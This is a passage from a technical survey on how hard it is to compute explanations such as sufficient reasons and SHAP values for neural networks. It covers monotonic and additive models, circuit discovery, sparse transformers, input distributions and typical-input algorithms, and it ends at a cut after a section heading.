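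El Harzli and colleagues also claimed that the problem becomes easy for monotonic networks with continuous neurons such as ReLUs. Their algorithm sets every input to its lowest value, measures how much each input raises the output when it alone returns to its actual value, and fixes the inputs in that order until the output is settled. This claim is wrong, as a small example shows. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when

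2 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + 0.6x₃ + 0.5x₄ ≥ 1.5

and the input is (1, 1, 1, 1). On their own, x₃ and x₄ raise the total, but x₁ and x₂ do nothing unless both are on. The algorithm fixes x₃ and x₄ first, reaches only 1.1, and has to add both of the others. It returns all four inputs, although x₁ and x₂ alone give a total of 2. The proof assumes that the effects of two inputs are in the same proportion through every hidden neuron, which fails when different neurons weight the inputs differently.

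No other polynomial-time algorithm can make the claim true unless P = NP, because monotonic ReLU networks can encode the clique problem. A clique is a group of points that are all connected to one another, and deciding whether a graph contains a clique of k points is NP-complete. We can give a network one input per point and, for each line between two points u and v, a neuron ReLU(xᵤ + xᵥ − 1). The sum of these neurons is the number of lines whose two points both have input 1. The output is 1 if the sum is at least k(k − 1)/2, the number of lines in a clique of k points. If the graph has at least that many lines, the output is 1 when all inputs are 1, and that output has a sufficient reason with at most k inputs exactly when the graph contains a clique of k points.

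El Harzli and colleagues tested their algorithm on monotonic networks for two datasets, one on loan defaults with 28 features and one on blog feedback with 276. The algorithm ran efficiently on both. The sets it returned were sufficient reasons, but they may have been larger than necessary.

Restricting networks to monotonic ones also does not make relevance monotone when δ is below 1, because a relevant set can stop being relevant when another input is added to it. For example, at the input (1, 0), the function x₁ OR x₂ outputs 1 with probability 3/4 when nothing is fixed, but with probability 1/2 when x₂ is fixed at 0.

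A ReLU network is monotonic if none of its weights is negative, which is easy to check. If some are negative, deciding whether the network is monotonic is coNP-complete, a known result for which *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) gives an explicit construction. Ruling out negative weights avoids this harder problem but limits what the network can compute. According to *On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025), a ReLU network without negative weights cannot compute or even approximate the maximum of its inputs, however deep it is. The maximum is a monotonic function, so ruling out negative weights also rules out some monotonic functions.

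### Additive models

In a linear classifier, each input shifts the total by an amount that doesn't depend on the other inputs. An additive model keeps this property but allows curves instead of straight lines. It outputs 1 if

β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) ≥ 0

where β₀ is a constant and each fᵢ is a function of one input. In a neural additive model, each fᵢ is a small neural network.

An algorithm can find a minimum-size sufficient reason as it would for a linear classifier, by ranking the inputs by how far each can push the total towards the other answer. The ranking requires the lowest or highest value of each fᵢ. If an input has only a few possible values, the algorithm can try them all. If the input can be any number in a range, finding the extreme values of a neural network fᵢ can be a hard problem.

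Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, worked out which explanations become easy:

| Task | Neural additive model, few values per input | Neural additive model, continuous inputs | General neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial time | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Find a minimum-size sufficient reason | polynomial time | coNP-hard | NP^coNP-complete |
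| Find the smallest change that alters the output | polynomial time | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Decide whether an input ever matters | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| SHAP values for a numerical output | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |
| SHAP values for a class, or counting completions | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The last two rows differ because of the final threshold. If the output is the total, the SHAP value of an input is fᵢ at its actual value minus the average of fᵢ. A classifier only outputs whether the total is above or below zero, so its SHAP values depend on how the inputs combine. These tasks become tractable again when each input has few possible values and the numbers have limited precision, just as they do for linear classifiers with small integer weights.

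An exact check of a δ-relevant set also requires counting completions when δ is below 1. So an additive model makes it easy to find the smallest set that guarantees the output, but not to compute exactly how probable the output is for a given set. Sampling can still estimate that probability.

Continuous inputs are hard in theory but may be manageable in practice, because each fᵢ has only one input. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) uses a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, to narrow down the extreme value of each fᵢ in parallel until the inputs can be ranked. A binary search through the ranking then finds a minimum-size sufficient reason. With 784 inputs, this search takes about ten queries, whereas removing one input at a time takes 784 and guarantees only a subset-minimal set. In the paper's experiments, the new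 method was faster than existing algorithms for subset-minimal sets and found smaller explanations. The guarantee holds only when the free inputs stay within a chosen distance of their original values.

The researchers also showed why plotting the curves is not enough. In a model trained on credit data, one feature alone appeared from the plots to determine a positive answer, but small changes in either of two others could reverse that answer.

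Additive models pass the test for a guarantee and are easy to recognise, but they cannot compute some simple functions, such as whether exactly one of two bits is 1. The total would have to be at least zero for (0, 1) and (1, 0), and below zero for (0, 0) and (1, 1). This is impossible because the totals for the first pair of inputs have the same sum as the totals for the second pair, 2β₀ + f₁(0) + f₁(1) + f₂(0) + f₂(1). An additive model can suit a table of medical or financial records, where each column has its own meaning, but it suits images poorly because a single pixel means little without its neighbours.

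### Finding relevant neurons

Some researchers look for the relevant neurons inside a network instead of the relevant inputs. They call a connected group of neurons a circuit, not to be confused with a circuit of logic gates. A circuit is sufficient if it gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are removed.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is to find sufficient circuits. The basic problem is to find a sufficient circuit of at most u neurons for a given input. Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, so focusing on neurons does not avoid the difficulty of choosing among exponentially many sets of them.

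They then looked for a parameter that would make the problems tractable if it were kept small. For both the network and the requested circuit, they considered the number of layers, the largest layer width, the total number of neurons, the numbers of input and output neurons, and the largest weight and bias. Many of the problems remained W[1]-hard when they restricted parameters like these. W[1]-hardness is strong evidence against a fixed-parameter algorithm, just as NP-hardness is against a polynomial-time one. Keeping the network shallow does not help. Keeping the total number of neurons small would help, but only because a tiny network has few subsets of neurons to try.

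Adolfi and colleagues also found that hard versions of the problem cannot be approximated to within a fixed number of neurons or arbitrarily close to the optimal size, and that standard kinds of randomised algorithms do not solve them.

Fast algorithms do exist for a weaker goal, finding a quasi-minimal circuit. This is a sufficient circuit in which at least one neuron is necessary. For a single input, we can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes and then putting the last one back. The circuit fails without that neuron, but any number of the others may be unnecessary. A quasi-minimal circuit can therefore show where an intervention would break the behaviour, but it may be far too large to serve as an explanation.

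### Training a network to have a simple shape

Training can impose a convenient shape on networks that do not develop one by themselves. Jia and Rinard limited the neurons' thresholds when training binarised networks, and Marzouk and colleagues report that this made formal verification more efficient. The counters in the SHAP algorithm stop at these same thresholds, so a training method already exists for one half of the restriction. The other half is a small width, and how accurate a network can be under both limits is a separate question.

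In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, with almost all weights equal to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero, gradually moving from a dense network to the target sparsity. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Roughly one in four activations (the outputs of neurons and similar units) was nonzero.

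The models learned to predict Python code. To test whether sparsity made them simpler inside, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well with every other part of the network frozen at its average activation. Among models that predicted code with similar accuracy, the circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models.

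The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double ones. An attention head, which copies information between positions in the text, then passes the type of mark to the end of the string. The four components at the centre of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

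Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the text so far. More text dilutes the average, which suggested that the model would fail on long lists. The complete model did fail on them, as did dense models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit captures something real about the network, although the researchers hand-picked circuits that seemed simple.

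More recently, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be interpreted one at a time, far more than in dense models.

Sparser models predicted code less well when the total number of weights was held constant. Larger models reduced this tradeoff between sparsity and performance, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They described sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models.

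Sparsity alone also provides no guarantee, because the hard cases can be sparse. In the network that encodes a satisfiability formula, each hidden neuron has only three inputs. If the formula has 3,000 variables, the network uses only one in a thousand of the possible connections between the inputs and the hidden layer, about the same share as in the sparsest transformers. The hidden neurons also have the lowest possible threshold, since one true variable is enough to make them fire. The output neuron takes input from every hidden neuron, but a tree of two-input AND gates can replace it. The resulting network is sparse and has low thresholds throughout, yet its SHAP values are still #P-hard to compute, so low thresholds must be combined with a small width to make the computation tractable.

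The circuit search isn't guaranteed to find the smallest circuit either, because it adjusts a mask over the nodes by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step improvement used in training. The results therefore show that sparse training can make a heuristic search more successful, but they don't show that it makes finding the smallest circuit tractable.

### How narrow a useful network can be

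Combining a small width with low thresholds gives the clearest guarantee, but it is also the restriction that useful networks are least likely to satisfy. If the first layer has three on-off neurons, it passes on three bits, so the rest of the network can distinguish at most eight groups of images, which is too few to separate the ten digits. Ten neurons allow 1,024 groups, but the first layer still has to reduce each image to ten bits.

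A neuron with a low threshold is useful only if it ignores most pixels. A neuron that compares all 784 pixels of a random image with its weights will find about 392 agreements, so with a threshold of 5 it will practically always fire and carry no information. A neuron that reads only ten random bits reaches the same threshold about 62% of the time, but ten such neurons can read at most 100 of the 784 pixels. Real images are not random, and some tasks may need only a few well-chosen pixels, but limits this tight severely restrict general image recognition.

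A network's width is easy to read off, but it is hard to find a narrower network that computes the same function, or to tell whether one exists. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proved that finding the smallest number of hidden neurons for two-hidden-layer ReLU networks is NP-hard, even with only one input.

The sparse transformers tend in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues made their models wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant, and this improved both prediction and interpretability. One of their circuits uses channel 1,711, so the model has more than 1,700 channels for passing information between layers. Even if each channel could only be on or off, the number of combinations would have more than 500 digits.

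Individual circuits are much narrower. The circuit for quotation marks relies on two neurons and one attention head, so an exact analysis of it is far more plausible. But Gao and colleagues obtained this circuit by freezing the rest of the model at its average activations and testing what remained on one kind of task. An exact explanation of the circuit would therefore apply to the pruned network, but the full model could respond differently to the same input.

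## Assumptions about the distribution of inputs

A relevant set keeps the output unchanged when the other inputs, the free ones, are random, so whether a set is relevant depends on the distribution of those random values. So far, each free input has been set by a fair coin flip. In a photograph, this produces noise, and how a network classifies noise is rarely of interest. Filling in the free inputs from real data gives more natural images, but it changes which sets are relevant and how hard they are to find.

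### Conditioning and replacement

Suppose a distribution D produces complete inputs z, such as photographs. There are two ways to use it to fill in the inputs outside a set S:

- **Conditioning** keeps only those z that agree with x on S. This is the original definition of a relevant set, with D in place of the coin flips.
- **Replacement** takes any z and overwrites its values on S with those of x, even if the two don't fit together. The set is δ-relevant if the resulting mixture gives the output Φ(x) with probability at least δ.

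The two methods agree when the inputs are independent of one another, as coin flips are. They can disagree when inputs are correlated. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that should recognise boats but really responds to water. We can reduce it to two bits, with these shares of photographs:

| | Water | No water |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 45% | 5% |
| No boat | 5% | 45% |

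Suppose a classifier outputs 1 when a photograph contains water, and the photograph to explain shows a boat on water. If we fix only the boat, conditioning draws the rest of the photograph from those that contain a boat. Since 90% of them also contain water, the output stays at 1 with probability 0.9. Under replacement, the rest comes from a random photograph, and the probability is 0.5. At δ = 0.9, the boat is therefore a relevant set under conditioning, even though the classifier's output does not depend on boats.

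SHAP values differ in the same way. Conditioning gives 0.3 to the water and 0.2 to the boat, while replacement gives 0.5 to the water and nothing to the boat. Researchers call the first version conditional SHAP and the second interventional SHAP. A simpler variant, baseline SHAP, takes all the missing values from one reference input, such as a black image.

### Realistic completions and faulty classifiers

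Wäldchen and colleagues defended their choice of the uniform distribution with the example of a classifier that recognizes boats by the water around them. If every completion of a boat contains water, marking the boat as relevant seems correct and the classifier appears to work, although it will fail on photographs of other objects on water. If the completions ignore the link between boats and water, the output stays constant only when the water is fixed, which reveals the fault.

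In contrast, *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) argues that replacing some of an input's features with values from other data points would be justified only if all features were independent. Replacement evaluates the model on highly unrealistic inputs, such as a handwritten digit with some of its pixels taken from elsewhere. These inputs lie off the data manifold, which is the part of the input space where real data lie. Training does little to constrain a network's output on such inputs, so a set can fail the test of relevance because of behaviour that never occurs in use.

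Replacement is better for finding out which inputs a network uses, and conditioning is better for finding out which inputs are enough to predict its output on ordinary data. Someone auditing the boat classifier needs to know which inputs it uses.

Conditioning can sometimes reveal the fault too, provided the data contain exceptions. In the table above, 5% of photographs show a boat without water. Raising δ to 0.95 disqualifies the boat, and every relevant set must then include the water. If the data contain no boats on dry land, no threshold up to 1 will separate the boat from the water.

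### Uniform and independent inputs

In an independent distribution, each input has its own probabilities, which don't depend on the values of the other inputs. The uniform distribution is the special case where every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* that for independent inputs, computing SHAP values is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output.

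One direction follows from the fact that SHAP values add up to the actual output minus the average. The other direction has to deal with a sum over exponentially many sets. Suppose we fix each of n inputs at its actual value with probability z/(1 + z) and otherwise draw it at random as before. The chance of fixing exactly a given set of k inputs is zᵏ/(1 + z)ⁿ, so the average output is

(v₀ + z v₁ + z² v₂ + … + zⁿ vₙ) / (1 + z)ⁿ

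where vₖ is the sum of the average outputs over all sets of k fixed inputs. Computing this average for n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which determine every vₖ. These totals are all that the SHAP formula needs, because it gives equal weight to sets of equal size.

When input features are independent, SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time for linear regression, decision trees, sums of trees and binary decision diagrams. Computing them is #P-hard for logistic regression, which is equivalent to a single sigmoid neuron, even when each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

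When the average is easy to compute, a relevant set is also easy to check, but finding a small one is still hard, even for decision trees with fair coins. Markovian distributions, Bayesian networks and flexible generative models can all represent fair coins. An efficient method that worked for every network and every distribution in one of these classes would therefore also work for fair coins, which the approximation theorem rules out unless P = NP. An assumption about the data could make small relevant sets easy to find only if it excluded fair coins or came with a restriction on the network.

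Wäldchen and colleagues also conjecture that their hardness results extend to many of the distributions Anchors could use, which cover only inputs close to the one being explained.

### Markovian inputs

In a Markovian distribution, the inputs form a sequence, and each one depends directly only on the one before it. Daily weather is a common example. If we know the weather on Monday and Thursday, then also knowing the weather before Monday or after Thursday doesn't help us predict Tuesday and Wednesday.

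*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2024) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for conditional SHAP values when inputs follow a Markovian distribution. The algorithm works for decision trees and for weighted automata, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and multiply by a matrix for each symbol. It requires every transition to have a probability above zero.

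To condition on a set of fixed inputs, we have to divide by the probability that those inputs take their actual values. This step is difficult because the probability is different for every set. In a Markov chain, the probability is a product with one factor for each gap between neighbouring fixed inputs, so an automaton can divide by one factor at a time as it reads the sequence, storing only the position of the last fixed input.

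The same idea works if each input depends on only the last few inputs. This suits some time series better than text or images. In text, a closing quotation mark can depend on an opening mark hundreds of characters earlier. In an image of 28 by 28 pixels read row by row, the pixel directly above is 28 places back. A chain whose state records the last 28 black-and-white pixels has 2²⁸, or about 268 million, possible states.

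### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others. One of the simplest is naive Bayes, where a single variable influences all the rest, as a disease might cause several symptoms that are otherwise independent.

Van den Broeck and colleagues proved that conditional SHAP values are NP-hard to compute for naive Bayes distributions, even if the model only returns the value of one variable. They point out that restricting the model further cannot help, since it is already as simple as possible. The problem is also NP-hard for larger families of distributions that include naive Bayes, such as general Bayesian networks and probabilistic circuits.

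The contrast with Markov chains comes from how the variables are connected. In a chain, fixing an input makes everything before it independent of everything after it. Fixing a symptom in naive Bayes does not make the other symptoms independent of each other, because they are still linked through the disease.

This hardness is specific to SHAP values. Suppose a model outputs whether a patient has a disease, half of all patients have it, and each symptom is three times as likely in patients who have it. One symptom raises the probability of the disease to 75%, and two raise it to 90%. To find the fewest symptoms that reach a threshold, we can rank them by the strength of their evidence and add them in that order. A SHAP value is harder to compute because it averages over every combination of symptoms, each with its own probability. The difficulty of finding relevant sets still comes from the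 network. If an arbitrary network replaces this simple model, the problem is as hard as it is when the inputs are fair coin flips.

### Finite datasets

An empirical distribution picks an example from a dataset at random. Representing the uniform distribution on d bits would take 2^d examples, so the argument that rules out the richer classes doesn't apply. Averages are also easy to compute, in one pass through the data.

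Computing conditional SHAP values is nevertheless #P-hard. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove this by explaining an input of all ones and turning the dataset into a logical formula with one clause for each 0 in the data. Each clause encodes the fact that an example with a 0 in one of the fixed inputs cannot match them. Anyone who can compute the SHAP values can then count the settings that satisfy such formulas.

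Checking a relevant set is easy for any network. We run the network once on each example, keep the examples that match on S, and count how many have the same output. Replacement also takes one run per example.

Choosing the set can still be hard. Bassan and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find subset-minimal relevant sets for individual outputs of neural networks under empirical distributions. For minimum-size sets, they ruled out approximation within any constant factor, even with a dataset of one example. One example can be enough because freed inputs are replaced with its values. If the example is all zeros and the explained input is all ones, fixing an input sets it to 1 and freeing it sets it to 0. Choosing a set is then the same as choosing values for a formula's variables, which is again the satisfiability problem. Explanations averaged over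 all inputs are easier to find.

Conditioning on a dataset that contains the explained example x is much easier when δ = 1. A set of inputs is then sufficient if every example with a different output differs from x on at least one input in the set. Finding the fewest inputs that rule out all these examples is a set cover problem. A greedy algorithm repeatedly adds the input that rules out the most remaining examples. With 10,000 examples, a standard bound guarantees that the resulting set is at most about ten times the minimum size. The algorithm runs the network once per example, and the guarantee holds for any network.

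But an explanation checked only against a dataset may reveal almost nothing about the network. Suppose the dataset has 10,000 examples whose bits are independent fair coin flips, and we fix 20 bits of one example. The expected number of other examples that match is 9,999/2²⁰, or about 0.01. About 99% of the time, there is no other match that could have a different output, so almost any set of 20 bits looks sufficient. About a dozen well-chosen bits would look sufficient even if the network assigned its outputs at random. The size of these explanations depends mainly on the size of the dataset, and doubling the data adds about one bit.

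Real features are correlated, so more examples will usually match than if the features were independent. But an identity number is different for every person in a table, so fixing it alone leaves one row and appears to explain any decision. If the explained input is not in the dataset, there may be no match. Van den Broeck and colleagues follow a convention that sets the average output to 0 in that case, regardless of the model.

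We could require at least 220 matches, the number of completions that the sampling test for relevant sets needs for a gap of 0.1. With 10,000 examples made of fair coin flips, fixing five bits leaves about 312 matches and fixing six leaves about 156, so normally only sets of up to five bits would pass.

### Why replacement is easier for simple models

Replacement avoids the division that makes conditioning difficult. For an empirical distribution, the replacement SHAP value is the average of the baseline SHAP values computed with each example as the baseline. If a model's baseline SHAP values can be computed quickly, its replacement SHAP values can be too.

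Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, extended this to hidden Markov models. In such a model, an unseen state changes step by step and each input depends on the current state. Hidden Markov models include independent, Markovian, naive Bayes and empirical distributions as special cases, so one algorithm covers them all. For decision trees, the results on exact SHAP values are as follows:

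| Distribution | Conditioning | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Markovian, with no zero transitions | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| Naive Bayes | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Empirical | #P-hard | polynomial time |
| Hidden Markov | #P-hard | polynomial time |

The widely used programs KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP typically compute the replacement version of SHAP values. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that, under standard assumptions, no modification of TreeSHAP can compute exact conditional SHAP values on empirical distributions in polynomial time.

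The replacement results also cover linear regression and tree ensembles that add up their trees' numeric outputs. They do not cover ensembles that vote on a class, for which all three kinds of SHAP value are hard to compute. The final threshold causes this difficulty, as it does with additive models.

Assuming a simpler input distribution usually does not make SHAP tractable for neural networks. Marzouk and colleagues found that even baseline SHAP, which involves no random values, is hard to compute for several kinds of network. The exception is the narrow binarised network, for which their algorithm works under every distribution that a tensor train can represent. These distributions include hidden Markov models, so SHAP remains tractable for these networks even under a realistic distribution.

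### Learned generative models

When no simple distribution fits the data, a second, generative model can learn to produce likely values for the free inputs given the fixed ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* proposes this approach and an alternative, which trains a model to predict the value of each set without generating any inputs. Bassan and colleagues list other options, including conditional diffusion models, which turn noise into data step by step, and generators designed for tables.

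If we can sample from the learned model, the sampling test works as before, but its guarantee applies only to the completions the model generates. For example, if the model always adds water to boats, the boat will pass the test with high confidence.

Exact conditioning on some of a generator's outputs can be intractable even when the generator is fast. Suppose a generator draws random bits and adds one more bit that is 1 if they satisfy a given Boolean formula. It produces complete examples quickly, but producing one with the last bit fixed at 1 requires finding a solution to the formula, which is NP-hard. Learned conditional models avoid this problem by approximating the conditional distribution, usually with no bound on the error.

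### Explanations that hold only for plausible inputs

Instead of assigning a probability to every input, we can divide inputs into plausible and implausible ones. An out-of-distribution detector is a classifier π that outputs 1 if an input resembles the data and 0 if it doesn't. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, studied explanations that need to hold only for inputs that the detector accepts. A set S is then a sufficient reason if, for every way of filling in the other inputs,

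π(xₛ; z) = 1 implies Φ(xₛ; z) = Φ(x)

where (xₛ; z) takes the values of x on S and those of z elsewhere.

The running example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1. An ordinary sufficient reason for "0" must guarantee that classification even if the free pixels show part of a cat. With a detector, such completions no longer count, so explanations can get smaller. They cannot get larger, because every ordinary sufficient reason is still sufficient.

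Finding them can be much harder, however. For a decision tree, even a subset-minimal sufficient reason becomes NP-hard to find when the detector is a neural network. Amir and colleagues obtained similar results for other tasks. In their results, "tree" includes decision diagrams that test each variable at most once on a path:

| Task | Tree alone | Tree with neural detector | Linear classifier alone | Linear classifier with neural detector |
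|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change that alters the output | polynomial time | NP-complete | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Find a minimum-size sufficient reason | NP-complete | NP^coNP-complete | polynomial time | NP^coNP-complete |
| Count completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

With a neural detector, every task is as hard as it is for a neural network, however simple the classifier. To prove this, suppose we want to explain why a network g gives the output g(x). We build a detector that accepts only x and the inputs on which g gives a different output, and pair it with a classifier that outputs 1 on x and 0 everywhere else. A small tree or a single linear neuron can compute this classifier. A set of features is a sufficient reason for the classifier's output on x only if the detector accepts no completion except x. In that case g gives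 the same output on all completions, so the set is also a sufficient reason for g(x).

If the classifier is a neural network, adding a neural detector leaves these problems in the same complexity classes, because one larger network can compute the combination of the two. The classes also stay the same for the decision diagrams when the detector is another diagram.

Linear classifiers don't have this property, assuming P ≠ NP. Finding the smallest change that alters the output becomes NP-complete even when the detector is also linear. Suppose changing each feature adds a certain weight to a total. The classifier changes its output if the total is at least 100, and the detector accepts the input if the total is at most 100. Any valid change must then add up to exactly 100, and choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given sum is a classic NP-complete problem.

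A detector can also undo the benefit of sampling, because we would have to discard every completion it rejects, and random pixels almost never form a plausible photograph. No faster method works in general unless P = NP. Suppose a detector accepts only x and the solutions of a formula, and a classifier changes its output on those solutions. If the formula has no solution, the output never changes on accepted inputs, but if it has at least one, the output stays the same on at most half of them. Even a rough estimate of relevance would therefore decide satisfiability.

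Good detectors are also difficult to build. Amir and colleagues note that modelling the distribution of the features is often harder than the original classification task. Computing explanations efficiently would require both the detector and the classifier to be simple, and a simple detector is unlikely to be accurate for images.

### Known constraints between features

Sometimes people know exactly which inputs are impossible. In a medical table, for instance, no man is pregnant. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, studied sufficient reasons that need to hold only for inputs that satisfy such constraints. They proved that every ordinary sufficient reason contains one that is sufficient under the constraints, so constraints can make explanations shorter.

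Constraints on the inputs can also create misleading explanations. Suppose a classifier reads only whether it is raining, and rain always makes the road wet. On a day with no rain and a dry road, "no rain" is a sufficient reason for the output. So is "the road is dry", because a dry road implies no rain. This is a strictly logical version of the boat example, since the classifier never reads the state of the road.

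The number of such explanations can grow exponentially. In one of Cooper and Amgoud's examples, a classifier uses only the last of n features, and a constraint makes that feature 1 exactly when at least ⌊n/2⌋ of the others are 1. If there are 21 features and all are 1, any ten of the first 20 guarantee the output. That gives 184,756 explanations besides the correct one, which is the last feature alone.

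Cooper and Amgoud solve this by comparing the coverage of explanations, meaning the set of possible inputs to which each one applies. They discard an explanation if another covers all the same inputs and more. "No rain" covers all days without rain, including those when the road is wet for some other reason. "The road is dry" covers only some of those days, so they discard it.

Comparing each explanation with every alternative that might cover more inputs makes the chosen explanations more accurate but harder to find. Cooper and Amgoud found that finding an explanation becomes much harder under constraints. Examining only a sample of the possible inputs greatly reduces the worst-case computation, but the explanations are then no longer guaranteed to be consistent with one another.

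Coverage also solves part of the boat problem. If every boat is on water but some photographs show water without a boat, "water" covers more photographs than "boat", and the rule correctly keeps only "water". If boats and water always occur together, the two explanations cover the same photographs and the rule keeps both. Finding out which one the classifier uses would then require testing it on an input outside the data, such as a boat on dry land.

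## Explaining typical inputs instead of every input

The approximation theorem does not rule out an algorithm that explains most inputs and fails on a few. In *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021) gave such an algorithm for classifiers whose outputs usually have small explanations. Bassan and colleagues averaged relevance over all inputs and looked for one set of input features that describes how the network behaves in general.

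### Average certificate complexity

The average certificate complexity C of a classifier is the average size of an input's smallest sufficient reason over uniformly random inputs. In the three-input circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃), the four inputs with x₃ = 0 need only that bit, and the other four need two bits each, so C is 1.5.

Blanc and colleagues' algorithm runs the classifier on inputs it selects and does not use the classifier's weights. The user picks a relevance threshold δ below 1 and a failure probability β. For all but a fraction β of random inputs, the algorithm returns a δ-relevant set whose size is polynomial in C, 1/(1 − δ) and 1/β. This size bound does not depend on the number of input features, d. The running time is polynomial in d and the same three quantities.

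This is compatible with the approximation theorem because the algorithm may fail on some inputs, and because its sets only have to be small compared with the average C, not with the smallest relevant set for each input.

The hard classifiers have a low C. In the ten-variable example, a random string almost certainly has a 0 among its padding inputs. Fixing that 0 and enough copies to determine each variable guarantees the output. This requires fixing one copy of each false variable and all seven copies of each true one, for an average of about 11.5 inputs including the padding 0. The theorem therefore covers these classifiers, and the all-ones string is one of the few inputs on which the algorithm may fail.

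### Following one path of a tree

The bits a decision tree tests on the way to a leaf are a sufficient reason for its output, so the path explains the output. People often explain a complicated model by training a tree to imitate it and reading off the path. But a tree that imitates the model well may be too large to build. A tree of depth 30 can have a billion leaves, even though each input goes through at most 30 tests.

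Blanc and colleagues never build the tree. They work out each test only when the input reaches it, which they call implicit learning. To choose a test, they use noise sensitivity, the probability that the output changes when each bit of a random input is redrawn with some small probability. The procedure for an input x is as follows:

1. Start with no bits fixed.
2. For each free bit, estimate by sampling how far fixing it would lower the noise sensitivity, averaged over its two possible values.
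3. Add the bit with the largest drop to the set, and fix it at its value in x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the set reaches a size chosen in advance.
5. Sample completions to test whether the set is δ-relevant, and report a failure if it is not.

If the noise redraws each bit of the three-input circuit with probability 0.2, the noise sensitivity is 0.118. Fixing x₃ lowers it to 0.048 on average, while fixing x₁ or x₂ lowers it only to 0.098, so the tree tests x₃ first. For the input (1, 1, 0), that test determines the output. For (1, 1, 1), the tree also tests x₁ and x₂ and returns all three bits as the explanation, although x₁ and x₂ alone would be enough. The tree gives short explanations on average, but not always the shortest one for a given input.

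Because step 2 averages over both values, the choice of test depends only on the bits fixed so far. Two inputs that agree on those bits get the same next test, so all the explanations come from a single tree.

### Why greedy anchor search can fail

Anchors also builds its rule one input at a time, but it adds the input that most increases the estimated relevance. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail on a classifier that outputs 1 when exactly one of two particular bits is 1 and ignores the other d − 2. Fixing both relevant bits determines the output, but fixing any single bit, relevant or not, leaves the output equally likely to be 0 or 1. The search therefore can't distinguish the relevant bits from the irrelevant ones and may add all d − 2 irrelevant bits first. A version of Anchors that keeps several candidate rules at once fails on similar examples.

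Noise sensitivity does reveal the difference. With the same noise as before, it is 0.18 for this classifier. Fixing an irrelevant bit leaves it at 0.18. Fixing one of the two relevant bits lowers it to 0.10, so noise is less likely to change the output, even though the output is no more predictable.

### Smyth's theorem

A low C means only that most inputs have small sufficient reasons, and the reasons for different inputs could be unrelated. The proof needs a single shallow decision tree that works for nearly all inputs. Blanc and colleagues use Smyth's theorem, a 2002 result in complexity theory, to show that for any error rate ε, some tree of depth at most about C²/ε⁹ agrees with the classifier on all but a fraction ε of random inputs.

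An earlier result on learning trees then shows that the noise-sensitivity tree is also accurate if it is somewhat deeper. If a tree is wrong on very few inputs, only a few inputs can end up in leaves where it is often wrong. For every other input, the bits on its path through the tree form a relevant set.

The resulting bound is polynomial but enormous. Multiplying out the steps of the proof gives a set size of the order of C⁶ / ((1 − δ)β)³⁰. With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is at least 10⁶⁰ before any constants, so at any practical size the algorithm could return every input and still meet the bound. The algorithm may do much better than its bound, as it does in the example with two relevant bits. But the numbers in the proof are unrealistic, which is the same problem Ben-David found with clustering.

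### Which classifiers qualify

By Smyth's theorem, a classifier with a low C behaves like a shallow decision tree on most random inputs. Requiring a low C therefore excludes some very simple models. For example, a single linear neuron can compute the majority vote of 101 bits, and its minimum-size sufficient reasons are easy to find. But each contains 51 bits, because 50 bits are never enough to determine the majority, so C is 51. Explanations can therefore be easy to compute even when C is high.

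Computing C exactly would require finding the smallest sufficient reason for every input, but showing that C is high can take much less computation. A sufficient reason must include every bit whose change alone would alter the output, so the average number of such bits is a lower bound on C. Counting them takes d + 1 runs per random string. For the majority vote, the bound is about 8, far below the true value of 51, so a low count doesn't show that C is low.

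Blanc and colleagues' paper is theoretical and does not estimate C for trained networks. Adversarial patches are a reason to expect C to be high for image classifiers, because C measures the size of sufficient reasons, and a sufficient reason has to guarantee the classification whatever patch is placed over the other pixels. The algorithm only has to return a relevant set, which can be much smaller.

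### Counting queries

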